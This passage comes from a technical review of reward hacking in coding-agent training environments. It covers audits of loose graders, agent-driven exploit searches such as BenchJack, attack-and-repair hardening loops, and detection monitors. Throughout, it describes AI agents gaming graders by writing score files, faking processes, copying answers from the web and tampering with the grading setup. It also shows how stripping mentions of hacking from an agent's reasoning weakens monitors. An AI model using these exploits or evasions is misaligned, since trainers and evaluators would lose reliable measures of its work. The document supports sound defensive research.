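- Rajan did not choose the projects at random. SWE-smith covers 123, and the audit used 12.
- The 873 exclude patches identical to the gold patch, which made up 7% of those extracted. The share of wrong fixes among all the patches would be slightly lower.
- No person labelled any of the cases. Models from one family wrote the test inputs and made all the judgements, so they could share the same blind spots.

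A second model reviewed the SWE-smith differences without access to the first model's verdicts. It confirmed 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and flagged 32 more. The share is therefore 6.4% counting only fixes that both models flagged, and 10.5% counting those that either model flagged. For R2E-Gym, the second model confirmed 25 of the 26 wrong fixes.

In 15 of the harmless SWE-smith cases, the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the gold patch did. A language model writes the reports for SWE-smith's planted bugs, so the report doesn't always match the fix.

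Rajan later audited 384 rewarded attempts from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces and found nine wrong fixes (2.3%). For two of them, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same code change, so a patch could ignore the bug and still earn the reward. The review was stricter than for SWE-smith, so the lower rate doesn't show that NVIDIA's data is cleaner. The audit cost $2.51 in model fees, so most teams reusing a dataset could afford this kind of check.

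### A quality score for choosing repairs

To choose which tasks to repair, Rajan combines four measurements into an environment quality score, or EQS:

EQS = 0.35V + 0.30(1 − H) + 0.20F₁ + 0.15D

V measures how well the grader separates good patches from bad ones. H is the share of the attacker's exploits that pass, so a high H lowers the score. F₁ measures how closely a model judge's verdicts match the results of running the code. D measures how suitable the task is for learning, based on the results of several models.

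Rajan keeps a task that scores above 0.70, sends one between 0.40 and 0.70 for repair, and drops anything lower. Take an invented task with V = 0.8, H = 0.5, F₁ = 0.6 and D = 0.4:

EQS = 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.28 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.61

This task falls in the repair range. Rajan set the weights in advance and did not fit them to evidence about which tasks damage training. Rajan uses the score only to select tasks for repair.

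The score has the same weakness as the percentages on Zhu and colleagues' checklist website, because good results on some measures can hide a serious flaw found by another. A task that scored 1 on V, F₁ and D but accepted half of all exploits would get 0.85, and Rajan's rule would keep it. This seems to have happened in the audit. Only eight of the 11 hackable tasks fell in the repair range and the drop range held a single task, so at least two hackable tasks must have scored high enough to keep. A trainer worried about reward hacking should look at H separately.

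### Repairs that don't work

The obvious repair is to add a test that the wrong patch fails. Rajan had a language model write such tests and ran each one on the gold patch first, because a useful test must accept the correct fix. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed, 65 (61.9%) rejected the gold patch, so adding them would have made the graders reject correct work. Some of these tests had simple bugs, such as importing code from the wrong place, and one required a function to do the opposite of what its documentation describes.

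Rajan then asked a model judge whether each test would block its target exploit, and ran the tests to check. The judge said that 92 tests worked. Running the tests could settle 61 of these claims, and 30 of those 61 were wrong. In 14 cases the test rejected the gold patch, and in 16 it accepted both the gold patch and the exploit. When tests that rejected the gold patch were discarded first, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases (38%).

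In the run without that first check, the judge marked seven of the eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. The quality score had moved 10 of the 11 tasks in the repair range up to "keep". The first version of the paper relied on the judge and reported nine of 11 tasks repaired, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat.

Rajan's own software also had two faults that raised no error. Three of the four repair runs took their exploits from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits they targeted were not the patches Rajan had verified. In addition, a script skipped any part of a patch that didn't apply and ran the tests anyway. A similar tool should stop whenever a patch does not apply in full.

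Repairs went much better once every new test was run and had to accept the gold patch and reject the wrong one. A second pass over the SWE-smith data had raised the number of confirmed wrong fixes to 324, and Rajan obtained a test that met both conditions for 290 of them. The other 34 still have no such test.

### Damaging a correct answer on purpose

To test graders that score data instead of code, Rajan damages the reference solution's correct output in known ways, such as by rescaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling the rows or cutting the file short. This is a form of mutation testing, which checks tests by feeding them deliberate errors, and it needs no language model.

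Rajan applied 780 such changes to 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks. On 35 tasks, the grader accepted no clearly wrong output. Four graders accepted results outside the task's stated precision, and one checked so little of each table that it passed a file with key values missing. Attacks by language models had not found any of these five weaknesses. A reviewer of scientific tasks would benefit from both methods, because mutation is good at finding loose tolerances and values the grader never reads, while attackers look for shortcuts.

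### Tests that reject correct work

Wrong solutions can reveal only false positives. To find false negatives, which recent audits suggest are also common, a reviewer needs correct solutions that differ from the gold patch.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of the tasks. Three experts had approved each task when OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024. The audit selected tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks it found make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

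OpenAI sorts most of the flaws into two kinds. Narrow tests, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, pass only if the fix is written in one particular way. In one example, the tests import a new function by a name that isn't in the bug report. Wide tests, found in 18.8%, check for work beyond what the task describes. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three faults.

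OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents and a researcher investigated these and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers working in parallel judged 249 broken (34.1%). The reviewers also found false positives. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An audit that relies on agents alone may undercount these loose tests.

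Both audits cover benchmarks, whereas Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined a training set, SWE-Gym, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They used two language models from different companies to search the tests for requirements that an agent could not have known about. For each suspected case, an agent wrote a fix that followed the bug report but handled that detail differently. They counted the task as flawed only if the tests rejected this fix and the models considered it reasonable.

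By this measure, 55% of the 2,001 tasks rejected correct work. Two researchers checked 45 of the flagged requirements without seeing the models' verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the report nor the code determined the required detail. Repairing flawed tasks also supported the finding. When the team added the missing requirement to a task's description, a small model solved the task about two more times in eight attempts, on average. For one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

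These errors are concentrated in tasks that look too hard. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that the small model never solved had a flawed test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Many trainers discard tasks that a model never solves, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3. This removes many flawed tasks, but tasks with no successes have little effect on training anyway. The flawed tasks that remain do affect the model. In one, the bug report asked for a warning without giving its wording, but the tests required the exact text of the original. All eight attempts added a warning. Two happened to match the text and earned the reward, while four others failed only because of their wording, so the reward favoured matching the text over fixing the bug.

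Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model on different sets of 512 tasks. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on original tasks of similar difficulty. Discarding the tasks that the model never solved gave no such gain. The study used one 9-billion-parameter model and three runs per set, and its results don't show how much of the benefit came from removing flawed tasks and how much from the tasks that replaced them.

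### Whether loose graders harm training

The same study also measured the effect of false positives. At least 26% of the distinct patches that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong. The team added tests that caught about a quarter of these wrong patches, trained again and found no detectable change in benchmark scores. But the benchmarks' graders also accept wrong patches, so the scores could not show whether the model was writing fewer of them.

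*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), by a different researcher, avoided this problem by scoring every model with stricter tests. Zhang published the main predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and a stricter version with about 105 each. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original tests as its reward and another with the stricter tests, kept everything else the same, and repeated this with five random seeds.

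The loose tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new problems the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points. The 95% upper limit on the harm was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the limit for harmless.

The loose tests did make real errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that failed the stricter tests and found that about 48% contained wrong code. In most of the others, the stricter tests were at fault. In about 12% of the groups where any attempt passed the loose tests, every passing attempt failed the stricter ones, so all the credit went to those answers. But the share of rewards going to such answers did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models to seek them out. Longer runs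 of 800 steps on two other small models showed no growth either, although one of those experiments was too weak to rule it out.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its tasks describe a set of trains and ask for a rule that explains which ones travel east, such as "trains with a red car". A loose grader checks only that the answer gives each train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name without finding a rule. A strict grader renames the trains before checking, so such a list fails.

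The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each grader. With the loose grader, the training reward and the strict score rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the strict grader, the gap stayed near zero.

Gupta and Joshi's explanation for such conflicting results is that how often a grader errs matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. Naming the trains works on every task of that kind, so a model that learns to do it is rewarded on all of them. MBPP's flawed tests accept particular wrong programs on particular problems, so a model rewarded for one of these programs learns little that helps it on other problems.

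*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this idea by planting errors in a grader. When the grader always accepted answers containing a certain word, training collapsed. When it accepted them 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the model did not exploit the error.

A reviewer should therefore check both how many tasks are hackable and whether one trick works across many of them. A score file that the agent can write to, like FrontierSWE's, is more worrying in training than unrelated gaps in test coverage that affect the same number of tasks.

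Zhang's study also suggests a way to find those gaps with little computation and no attacker. Before training, Zhang took 16 answers per problem from the model and counted how many passed the loose tests but failed the strict ones. These counts predicted fairly well which problems would later reward wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. About half of these rewards came from 18 of the 250 training problems, so a trainer could begin repairs with a short list. The method requires stricter tests to compare against.

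### When a model starts to hack

Rare hacks can still spread. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers gave a 1-billion-parameter model a hidden bonus for using an unrelated word in its writing. Their reward, with a weight *w* on the bonus, was:

reward = (1 − *w*) × score for the task + *w* × bonus

Before training, 7.8% of stories about an ancient forest contained the word "forgotten", and training raised this to half within 11 steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% after 100 steps. A reviewer reading 20 stories from before training would have had about a 3% chance of seeing "Tuesday" at all.

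The difficulty of the real task also affected how quickly hacking spread. In another writing exercise, the model had to follow rules about length, punctuation and vocabulary, and a hidden bonus rewarded the word "silver". When the model earned credit only for following every rule, which it almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half of its answers by step 38. When it could earn partial credit for seven achievable rules, this took 77 steps. Hacking also spread faster when the task was so easy that the model already had full marks. Prime Intellect attributes these results to models pursuing the hidden bonus when they have little left to gain from the real task.

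Some attempts to prevent the hack made it worse. A rule against the letter "v" ruled out "silver", but it also made the honest task harder, and the model hacked more. With an instruction not to write about metals, the hack appeared at step 41 instead of step 64. The instruction had a similar but smaller effect on a 3-billion-parameter model. These are small models trained with an artificial bonus, so the step counts will not carry over to coding agents. If the explanation does carry over, though, tests that reject correct work could make loose tests more dangerous by removing the honest way to earn the reward.

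### Effects beyond the task

A more serious concern is that a model rewarded for cheating might misbehave elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacks in the company's own coding environments also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated tests. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that preventing the hacking was one of three measures that avoided this misbehavior.

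Attempts to reproduce the result with open models have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models at AISI. Like Anthropic, they first told the models about the hacks, either in the instructions or through invented documents. The models learned to hack in most of these experiments, but wider misbehaviour varied greatly between models and runs. Much of it appeared in one test of whether a model will frame a colleague. In two of the four models, the documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so hacking may not explain all of the effect.

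Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models no such information. GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 discovered hacks on their own in varied coding environments, and also used them in some new environments. In tests of broader misbehaviour, the two trained models did essentially no worse than before. The researchers also told the models during training that reward hacking was terrible and must never happen, to see whether disobeying would make them worse in other ways, but this had almost no effect. The researchers caution that their training may have been too short or too narrow.

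Model families also differ in how readily they learn to hack. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. GPT-OSS models learned much more readily from worked examples. This difference limits what the training studies can show, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. A loose grader that did little harm in those studies could do more harm to a different model.

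## Audits in which agents search for flaws and repair them

Rajan's attacker worked on one task at a time and saw only what was in its prompt. An agent that can read an environment's source code and run its grader can also look for flaws that affect every task at once. BenchJack, the auditing system in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, uses agents this way. Its developers wanted to avoid the human effort of applying a checklist to each new benchmark.

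### How a BenchJack audit runs

BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. For the published results, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Code.

The agent first finds the script that starts an evaluation run, the scoring code, the task files and the place where a tested model's commands run. It then maps the trust boundary by marking each point where the tested model's output reaches the grader. It also lists every task so that it can later record which ones a flaw affects.

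Next, the agent scans the code for the eight classes of flaw. For each finding, it records the location, severity and affected tasks. It can run static scanners such as Bandit and Hadolint, but only as aids.

Finally, the auditing agent builds an exploit and runs the benchmark with it, because a score is much easier to check than a description of a flaw. The run must start from the benchmark's official entry point and use a default or minimal agent. The exploit may rely only on information and actions available to a model during a real run. Otherwise, the auditor could get a perfect score by changing files that no tested model can reach.

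Unlike most tested models, BenchJack can study the grader's code while it prepares the exploit. A successful exploit therefore proves that a flaw exists, but doesn't measure how often a model would find it unaided.

### Results on ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total. BenchJack produced a working exploit for each benchmark, and on nine of them it earned a near-perfect score without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked only on the database tasks.

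BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws. The evidence for these is weaker, because the scored runs confirm only the flaws that the ten exploits used. The rest come from the agent's own list, and the main results don't include the number that a person confirmed.

Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The exploits mainly used flaws in which the agent and grader shared a space, or the harness relied on output that the agent could alter. An attacker can use these flaws without knowing anything about the individual tasks. Gaps in scoring logic were more common, but the attacker usually had to exploit them case by case.

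The number of flaws in an environment is a poor measure of how hackable it is, because some flaws affect many more tasks than others. In a benchmark with 500 tasks, 20 bugs that each affect one task expose at most 4% of the tasks, while one score file that the agent can write to exposes all of them. A reviewer should record how many tasks each flaw affects and first repair the flaws that affect the most.

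### Searching again after a repair

Wang and colleagues then gave a second coding agent the exploits and the list of flaws, and had it repair the benchmarks. After one round, almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the repaired versions from scratch, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly hackable. Testing the repairs only by rerunning the old exploits would have overstated their effect on most of the benchmarks.

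The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The researchers repeated the cycle of repair and new search three times on these four. The share of hackable tasks fell in each round, ending at zero on WebArena and OSWorld and below 10% on the other two.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. They say the four benchmarks have strong isolation, predictable scoring and strict formats for reading answers. In the other benchmarks, the agent and grader may share a process, and changing the grader's code can't separate them. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the same paper names poor isolation as one of the main flaws in SWE-bench Pro, which is one of the four.

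A more serious limitation is that the repair cycle has no step to check that honest solutions still pass. A grader that rejected everything would have no hackable tasks, so the fall in the share of hackable tasks doesn't show how often the repairs make honest solutions fail.

### Attacks on terminal tasks

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) began a related series of studies with attackers that could not see the grader's code. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the instructions for terminal tasks from five collections, and told each model to pass without doing the work. They counted a task as hackable if at least one attempt passed and a model judge classified that attempt as a hack.

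The attackers passed 4,848 times. The judge ruled that 75% of these passes were hacks and the rest were honest solutions. On this basis, 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were hackable. In October, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported that 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) were hackable, including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (53%).

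The two papers probably use the same audit data. Both name the same three attackers and report 4,848 passing attempts and 3,632 hacks. Their task totals differ because 108 tasks appear in more than one collection, and the total of 1,968 includes them twice.

The difference in the number of hackable tasks is harder to explain. Both papers report 238 in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks. The whole increase of 86 is in the Terminal-Bench family. The June paper reports only 13 hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (15%). There appears to be no published reason for the change, so anyone who cites a rate for that benchmark should give both figures.

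Both rates are far below BenchJack's near-perfect score on Terminal-Bench, probably mainly because BenchJack could read the evaluation code and find one flaw that affected every task, while these attackers had only the instructions and workspace of a single task.

The attempts are available as a dataset, described in *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026). The team started with more than 40,000 attempts, narrowed them to 395 candidate tasks, and attacked those tasks again. The April version contains 331 hackable tasks, 3,632 records of hacks and 2,352 records of honest solutions. In 62% of the hacks, the agent submitted work that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Bercovich and colleagues note that these weaknesses are in individual tasks, not the harness, so one central repair will not remove them. Maintainers can use the dataset to find tasks to fix, and trainers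 can use it to decide which tasks to leave out.

A single task can also have several unrelated weaknesses. One SETA task asks the agent to set up a virtual display that works at three screen sizes. Agents passed by installing fake software packages, running a fake process, or replacing the program that reports the sizes. Blocking one of these routes would have left the other two open, which is a good reason to search again after each repair.

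### Moving the grader out of the agent's workspace

Zeng and colleagues start their repairs by separating the grader from the agent, because many terminal tasks run both in the same container.

The system first runs the reference solution in a disposable copy of the container and compares the files before and after. It lists the files that changed, along with any that the tests refer to, as expected outputs. When an agent later finishes the task, the system copies only the listed files into a fresh container and runs the grader there.

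The initial list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working folder, so that honest solutions don't lose a file they need. But this can let in too much, as in one task based on the astronomy library Astropy, where the agent's own test files were carried over with its work and could replace the real tests. A reviewer should therefore question every entry, as with a network allowlist, because the agent controls whatever is carried over.

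In coding tasks, the grader still has to run the agent's program. KernelBench also measures the program's speed, so Zeng and colleagues added a timer that runs outside the program.

### Alternating attack and repair

After separation, the system alternates between attack and repair for up to 15 rounds. An attacking agent has three attempts per round to earn the reward without doing the task. It can read the grader's code and the list of outputs. If it succeeds, a repairing agent studies the attack and changes the grader, the list or the agent's workspace. The system accepts the repair only if it passes three checks:

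- A model reviews the change and rejects it if it removes a real requirement or alters what counts as finishing the task.
- Stored honest solutions must still earn the reward.
- A new agent, which has seen neither the grader nor the reference solution, must solve the task honestly.

A rejected repair goes back to the repairing agent with the evidence, while an accepted one becomes the next target. The process usually ends when all three attacks in a round fail or the rounds run out.

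The fresh solve can reveal damage that the stored solutions miss. In an image classification task, one repair narrowed the list of outputs, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. The new agent then wrote an honest solution, which failed because it needed a file that was no longer on the list. The repairing agent put the file back and kept its new defences.

In an earlier version of the loop, Zhong and colleagues tested repairs to KernelBench only by running the reference solution. Attack success fell to zero, but the final grader also rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, because the repairs had blocked a standard way of submitting code that the reference solution did not use. After the team relaxed two of the defences, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions passed again and attack success stayed at zero.

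The earlier version did use an agent to check repairs on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. Gemini's attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%, but its honest success rate also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task about debugging a statistical model, a repair checked intermediate calculations against the reference. This blocked agents that faked the result but also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different method.

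### Results against a stronger attacker

Zeng and colleagues ran the newer loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, as both attacker and repairer. They then tested the results with stronger models, because trainers need graders that hold up against models more capable than those available for the review. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if it earned the reward and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, confirmed it was a hack.

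| Claude Opus 5's attempts | Original | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without seeing the grader's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with the grader's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

In tests where Opus 5 could not see the code, its attack success fell by 58 percentage points, and separation alone accounted for about 40 of them. Separation had an even larger effect when the researchers gave Opus 5 eight published exploit patterns as hints, reducing its success from 95.4% to 18.3%. All eight patterns involve tampering with the software around the grader, which a fresh container largely prevents.

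After the loop, Opus 5 could still hack 18 of the 102 tasks at least once in three attempts without seeing the code. About two-thirds of its attempts on those 18 succeeded. The remaining risk is therefore concentrated in a few tasks, which a trainer could drop.

The three checks kept the honest success rate close to its original level. When the researchers ran the loop without them, the rate fell to 71.2%. The measure slightly overstates honest success because it counts every rewarded attempt by an agent asked to work honestly, and no judge checked those attempts for hacks.

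The loop of repeated searches also did better than a single large repair. For comparison, the team collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task and repaired them all at once, using the same checks. When Opus 5 could see the code, it succeeded in 83.3% of attacks after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after the loop. The loop cost about $1.45 per task in model fees and the single repair cost $0.24, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra computing.

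The method worked less well on 155 tasks from SETA, where Opus 5's attack success rate without the code fell from 90.1% to 35.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. On 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5's attack success rate without the code fell from 93.1% to zero.

The loop cost about $1.65 per SETA task. At that price, hardening the 28,600 terminal tasks in Prime Intellect's July release would cost about $47,000. The estimate excludes the cost of the machines and some of the model calls, including those for judging attacks and reviewing repairs.

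Zeng and colleagues chose the 102 tasks because Luna could both solve and hack them, so the starting rate of 69.9% does not describe Terminal-Bench as a whole. They have not yet trained a model on the repaired environments, so the study shows that cheating became harder but not whether training on them produces a better model.

### What visible code means for public graders

Separation hardly helped when Opus 5 could read the grader's code. It stops an agent from altering the grader, but an agent that knows what the grader checks can still satisfy those checks without doing the task. Even after the full loop, Opus 5 hacked 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. The other two test models succeeded in hacking the tasks in 49.3% and 40.2% of attempts with the code visible.

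An openly published environment normally includes its grader, so anyone can read the grader's code. Whether the agent can read it during training depends on the setup. The lower row of figures may not apply if the harness withholds the grading files until scoring, as Prime Intellect now does for R2E-Gym, and the sandbox is properly offline.

The agent can still learn what the grader checks. With internet access, it could download the code from the registry. It may also have seen the code in earlier training, as OpenAI found with the gold patches in SWE-bench Verified. Or it can discover the checks by trial and error over thousands of scored training attempts. A model as capable as Opus 5 that sets out to cheat could therefore have a success rate anywhere between 12.1% and 63.1% on a published environment. Most models in training are not instructed to cheat, so their rate would probably start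 lower.

Keeping graders secret would make this kind of cheating harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from reviewing them. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers need the code. When the attacker inside the loop could not read the grader, the finished graders were much weaker, and Opus 5, attacking them without seeing their code, had a success rate of 25.8% instead of 12.1%. Zhong and colleagues also found that access to the code helped on one KernelBench task. Attackers that could read the grader twice found a certain way to distort its speed measurement, while a stronger model without the code never found it in 49 attempts.

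It is probably best to publish a shared environment's grader for reviewers but block the agent's access to it during training, including access to the sites that host it. Zeng and colleagues plan to publish their repaired graders, so future models may have read those as well.

### Adoption by Terminal-Bench

According to *every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 received an average of three hours of human review, and the developers also had an agent try to cheat on each one. Zhong and colleagues' attackers still found 13 hackable tasks.

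Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of the 89 tasks in May 2026, mostly for reasons other than hackable graders. Terminal-Bench (2026) lists outside software that had changed, limits on computing resources that were too tight, and instructions that did not match the tests. These faults mainly cause honest work to fail. A substantial revision can therefore leave a benchmark's hackable graders unrepaired.

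Zeng and colleagues report that the official Terminal-Bench repository has since adopted an earlier version of their loop to look for exploits. The announcement of Terminal-Bench 3.0 doesn't name the loop, but it describes similar practices. Reviewers run a cheating agent on each proposed task, along with a reference solution and a leading model. The grader now runs in its own container, which receives only the agent's saved outputs. This setup also lets the maintainers correct a grader later and rescore old attempts.

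The adoption is not fully independent evidence that the method is useful, because Ivan Bercovich, a co-author of both hardening studies, is a senior reviewer for Terminal-Bench 3.0. The announcement does not include the number of exploits the cheating agents found or the number of tasks the reviewers rejected as a result.

### How often automated reviewers miss known flaws

On an ordinary benchmark, nobody knows how many flaws an audit missed. Researchers can measure this only if they know the flaws in advance, usually because they planted them.

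EleutherAI built its coding problems for this kind of measurement. Each of the 26 kinds of exploit has its own weak grader, and a secure grader is included for comparison. An answer that passes the weak grader and fails the secure one is probably a hack, although it can be an honest answer with a bug. The researchers trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of the new ones.

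They therefore missed about two-thirds, even though the problem descriptions contained hints. Both models are small by current standards, and a leading model would probably miss fewer. The result is still a warning to anyone who wants to save money by auditing with a small open model.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a more general way to plant flaws. The designer wraps an existing environment in a layer that adds chosen hacks and watches every action. Each hack has a function *h*, where *o* is what the agent has just observed and *a* is its next action:

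h(o, a) = 1 if the action triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise

The layer can flag a hack without a model judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the layer to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a hidden solution and readable tests as the planted hacks. The layer can detect only hacks that the designer planted.

These projects measure how often agents use a planted flaw, not how often a reviewer finds it. The same environments could test how well an auditing tool finds the flaws without any information about them. No such test of BenchJack or the attack-and-repair loop appears to have been published, so their miss rates are unknown.

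There is more evidence on models that review the records of finished runs. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a test with 517 trajectories, of which 268 contain hacks of 54 kinds. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, and three software engineers checked them.

The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one trajectory at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The paper calls this score a detection rate, but it is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked trajectories and one for clean ones, rather than the share of hacks caught. Each F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On the full set, a detector that called every trajectory clean would score about 33%, so 45% is a poor result. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single trajectories but missed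 most of the hacks.

The models were fairly good at recognising changes to tests. They were much worse at recognising leaked information and misused tools, the hacks most closely related to an environment's network access and permissions. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the record had accepted the work.

Comparisons helped most when the majority of runs in a group were honest, so the method becomes less reliable during training as a hack spreads and honest runs become rare.

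Bercovich and colleagues ran a similar test on the Terminal Wrench records. GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of honest runs. The rate fell to 62% after a model rewrote the agents' reasoning to remove mentions of hacking, and to 44% when GPT-5.4 was given only the agents' actions and their results. The 82% rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary training because, as *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) explains, the agents' reasoning in the original records still refers to the instruction to cheat.

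Even if the monitor catches 82% of hacks, most of its alarms could be false. If 10 of 1,000 training runs contain hacks, it would catch about eight and also flag about 50 runs without hacks, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 60 records to find those eight.

### Objections to audits by agents

Many of the findings can be questioned because they rest on a model's opinion. Zhong and colleagues checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack by hand and found no mistakes. Even if these had been a random sample, the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The researchers don't report a similar check of the attempts that the judge accepted as honest, so some hacks may be missing from the count. In the later study, GPT-5.6 Sol judged all the attacks, including its own.

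Adding more judges may not help much. Three of the best models on TRACE agreed on about 91% of the records, which suggests they often make the same mistakes. Running code, where possible, gives better evidence, as in BenchJack's scored runs. Rajan describes another example, TestJack, which writes new tests for each passing solution and keeps only those that the gold patch passes. It rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks. Such tests can reject correct work, so people still need to review some rejections.

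On any single task, a failed search does not prove that the grader is robust. If three attacks fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. On one KernelBench task, Zeng and colleagues' loop stopped and labelled the grader robust after five repairs and three failed attacks. Opus 5 then found a way to do the work where the timer did not measure it.

A search is more informative when the same attacker, with the same number of attempts, tests an environment before and after repair. Across the three collections, Opus 5 could originally hack 295 tasks without seeing the grader's code. After the loop, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. This is good evidence that those tasks became harder for that model to hack, though it doesn't prove that they are sound.

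Some tasks will remain hackable however long agents search for flaws. Zhong and colleagues describe one in which the agent must erase a file by overwriting it several times. The grader runs in a container without access to the underlying disk, so it cannot distinguish overwriting from ordinary deletion. The maintainer has to redesign the task or remove it.

For shared environments, the most important objection to these audits is that they concentrate on graders. BenchJack looks for administrator rights, host access and open internet connections, but its last stage tries to raise the score, so it does not confirm flaws that leave the score unchanged. The attack-and-repair loop also misses such flaws. If an agent reached the internet but failed the task, the loop would record a failed attack and repair nothing.

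A sound grader also can't detect whether an agent copied a correct answer from the web. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that finding solutions online is the most common form of reward hacking on the benchmark. In version 3.0, agents keep internet access but are told not to look for solutions, an instruction the developers describe as surprisingly effective. CAISI found the same problem in its SWE-bench Verified records. It had allowed internet access so that agents could install software, and some agents used it to read newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. Repairing the grader would not have prevented this, so trainers still need to review network access and permissions separately.

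## Software supply-chain methods and where they fit

An audit helps other users only if they receive the same files that the auditor examined. All open-source software has this problem, because most programs install code from many people their users have never met. Developers have built several methods for checking such code, which are good at showing whether anyone has altered a package or added malware to it but show almost nothing about whether a grader accepts wrong work.

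### What each method proves

Pinning means installing one exact version of a package instead of the newest. Adding a hash strengthens the pin, because a hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents and changes whenever the file does. A lock file records the version and hash of every package a project installs, including the packages that those packages need. If the hashes match, the user has the same files as the lock file's author, but those files may have been unsafe from the start.

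Signed provenance shows where a package came from. The main standard for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Build level 1 requires a record of how the package was built, which helps catch mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so users can detect tampering after the build. Level 3 also protects the build itself by requiring the service to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep its signing keys away from the code it is building.

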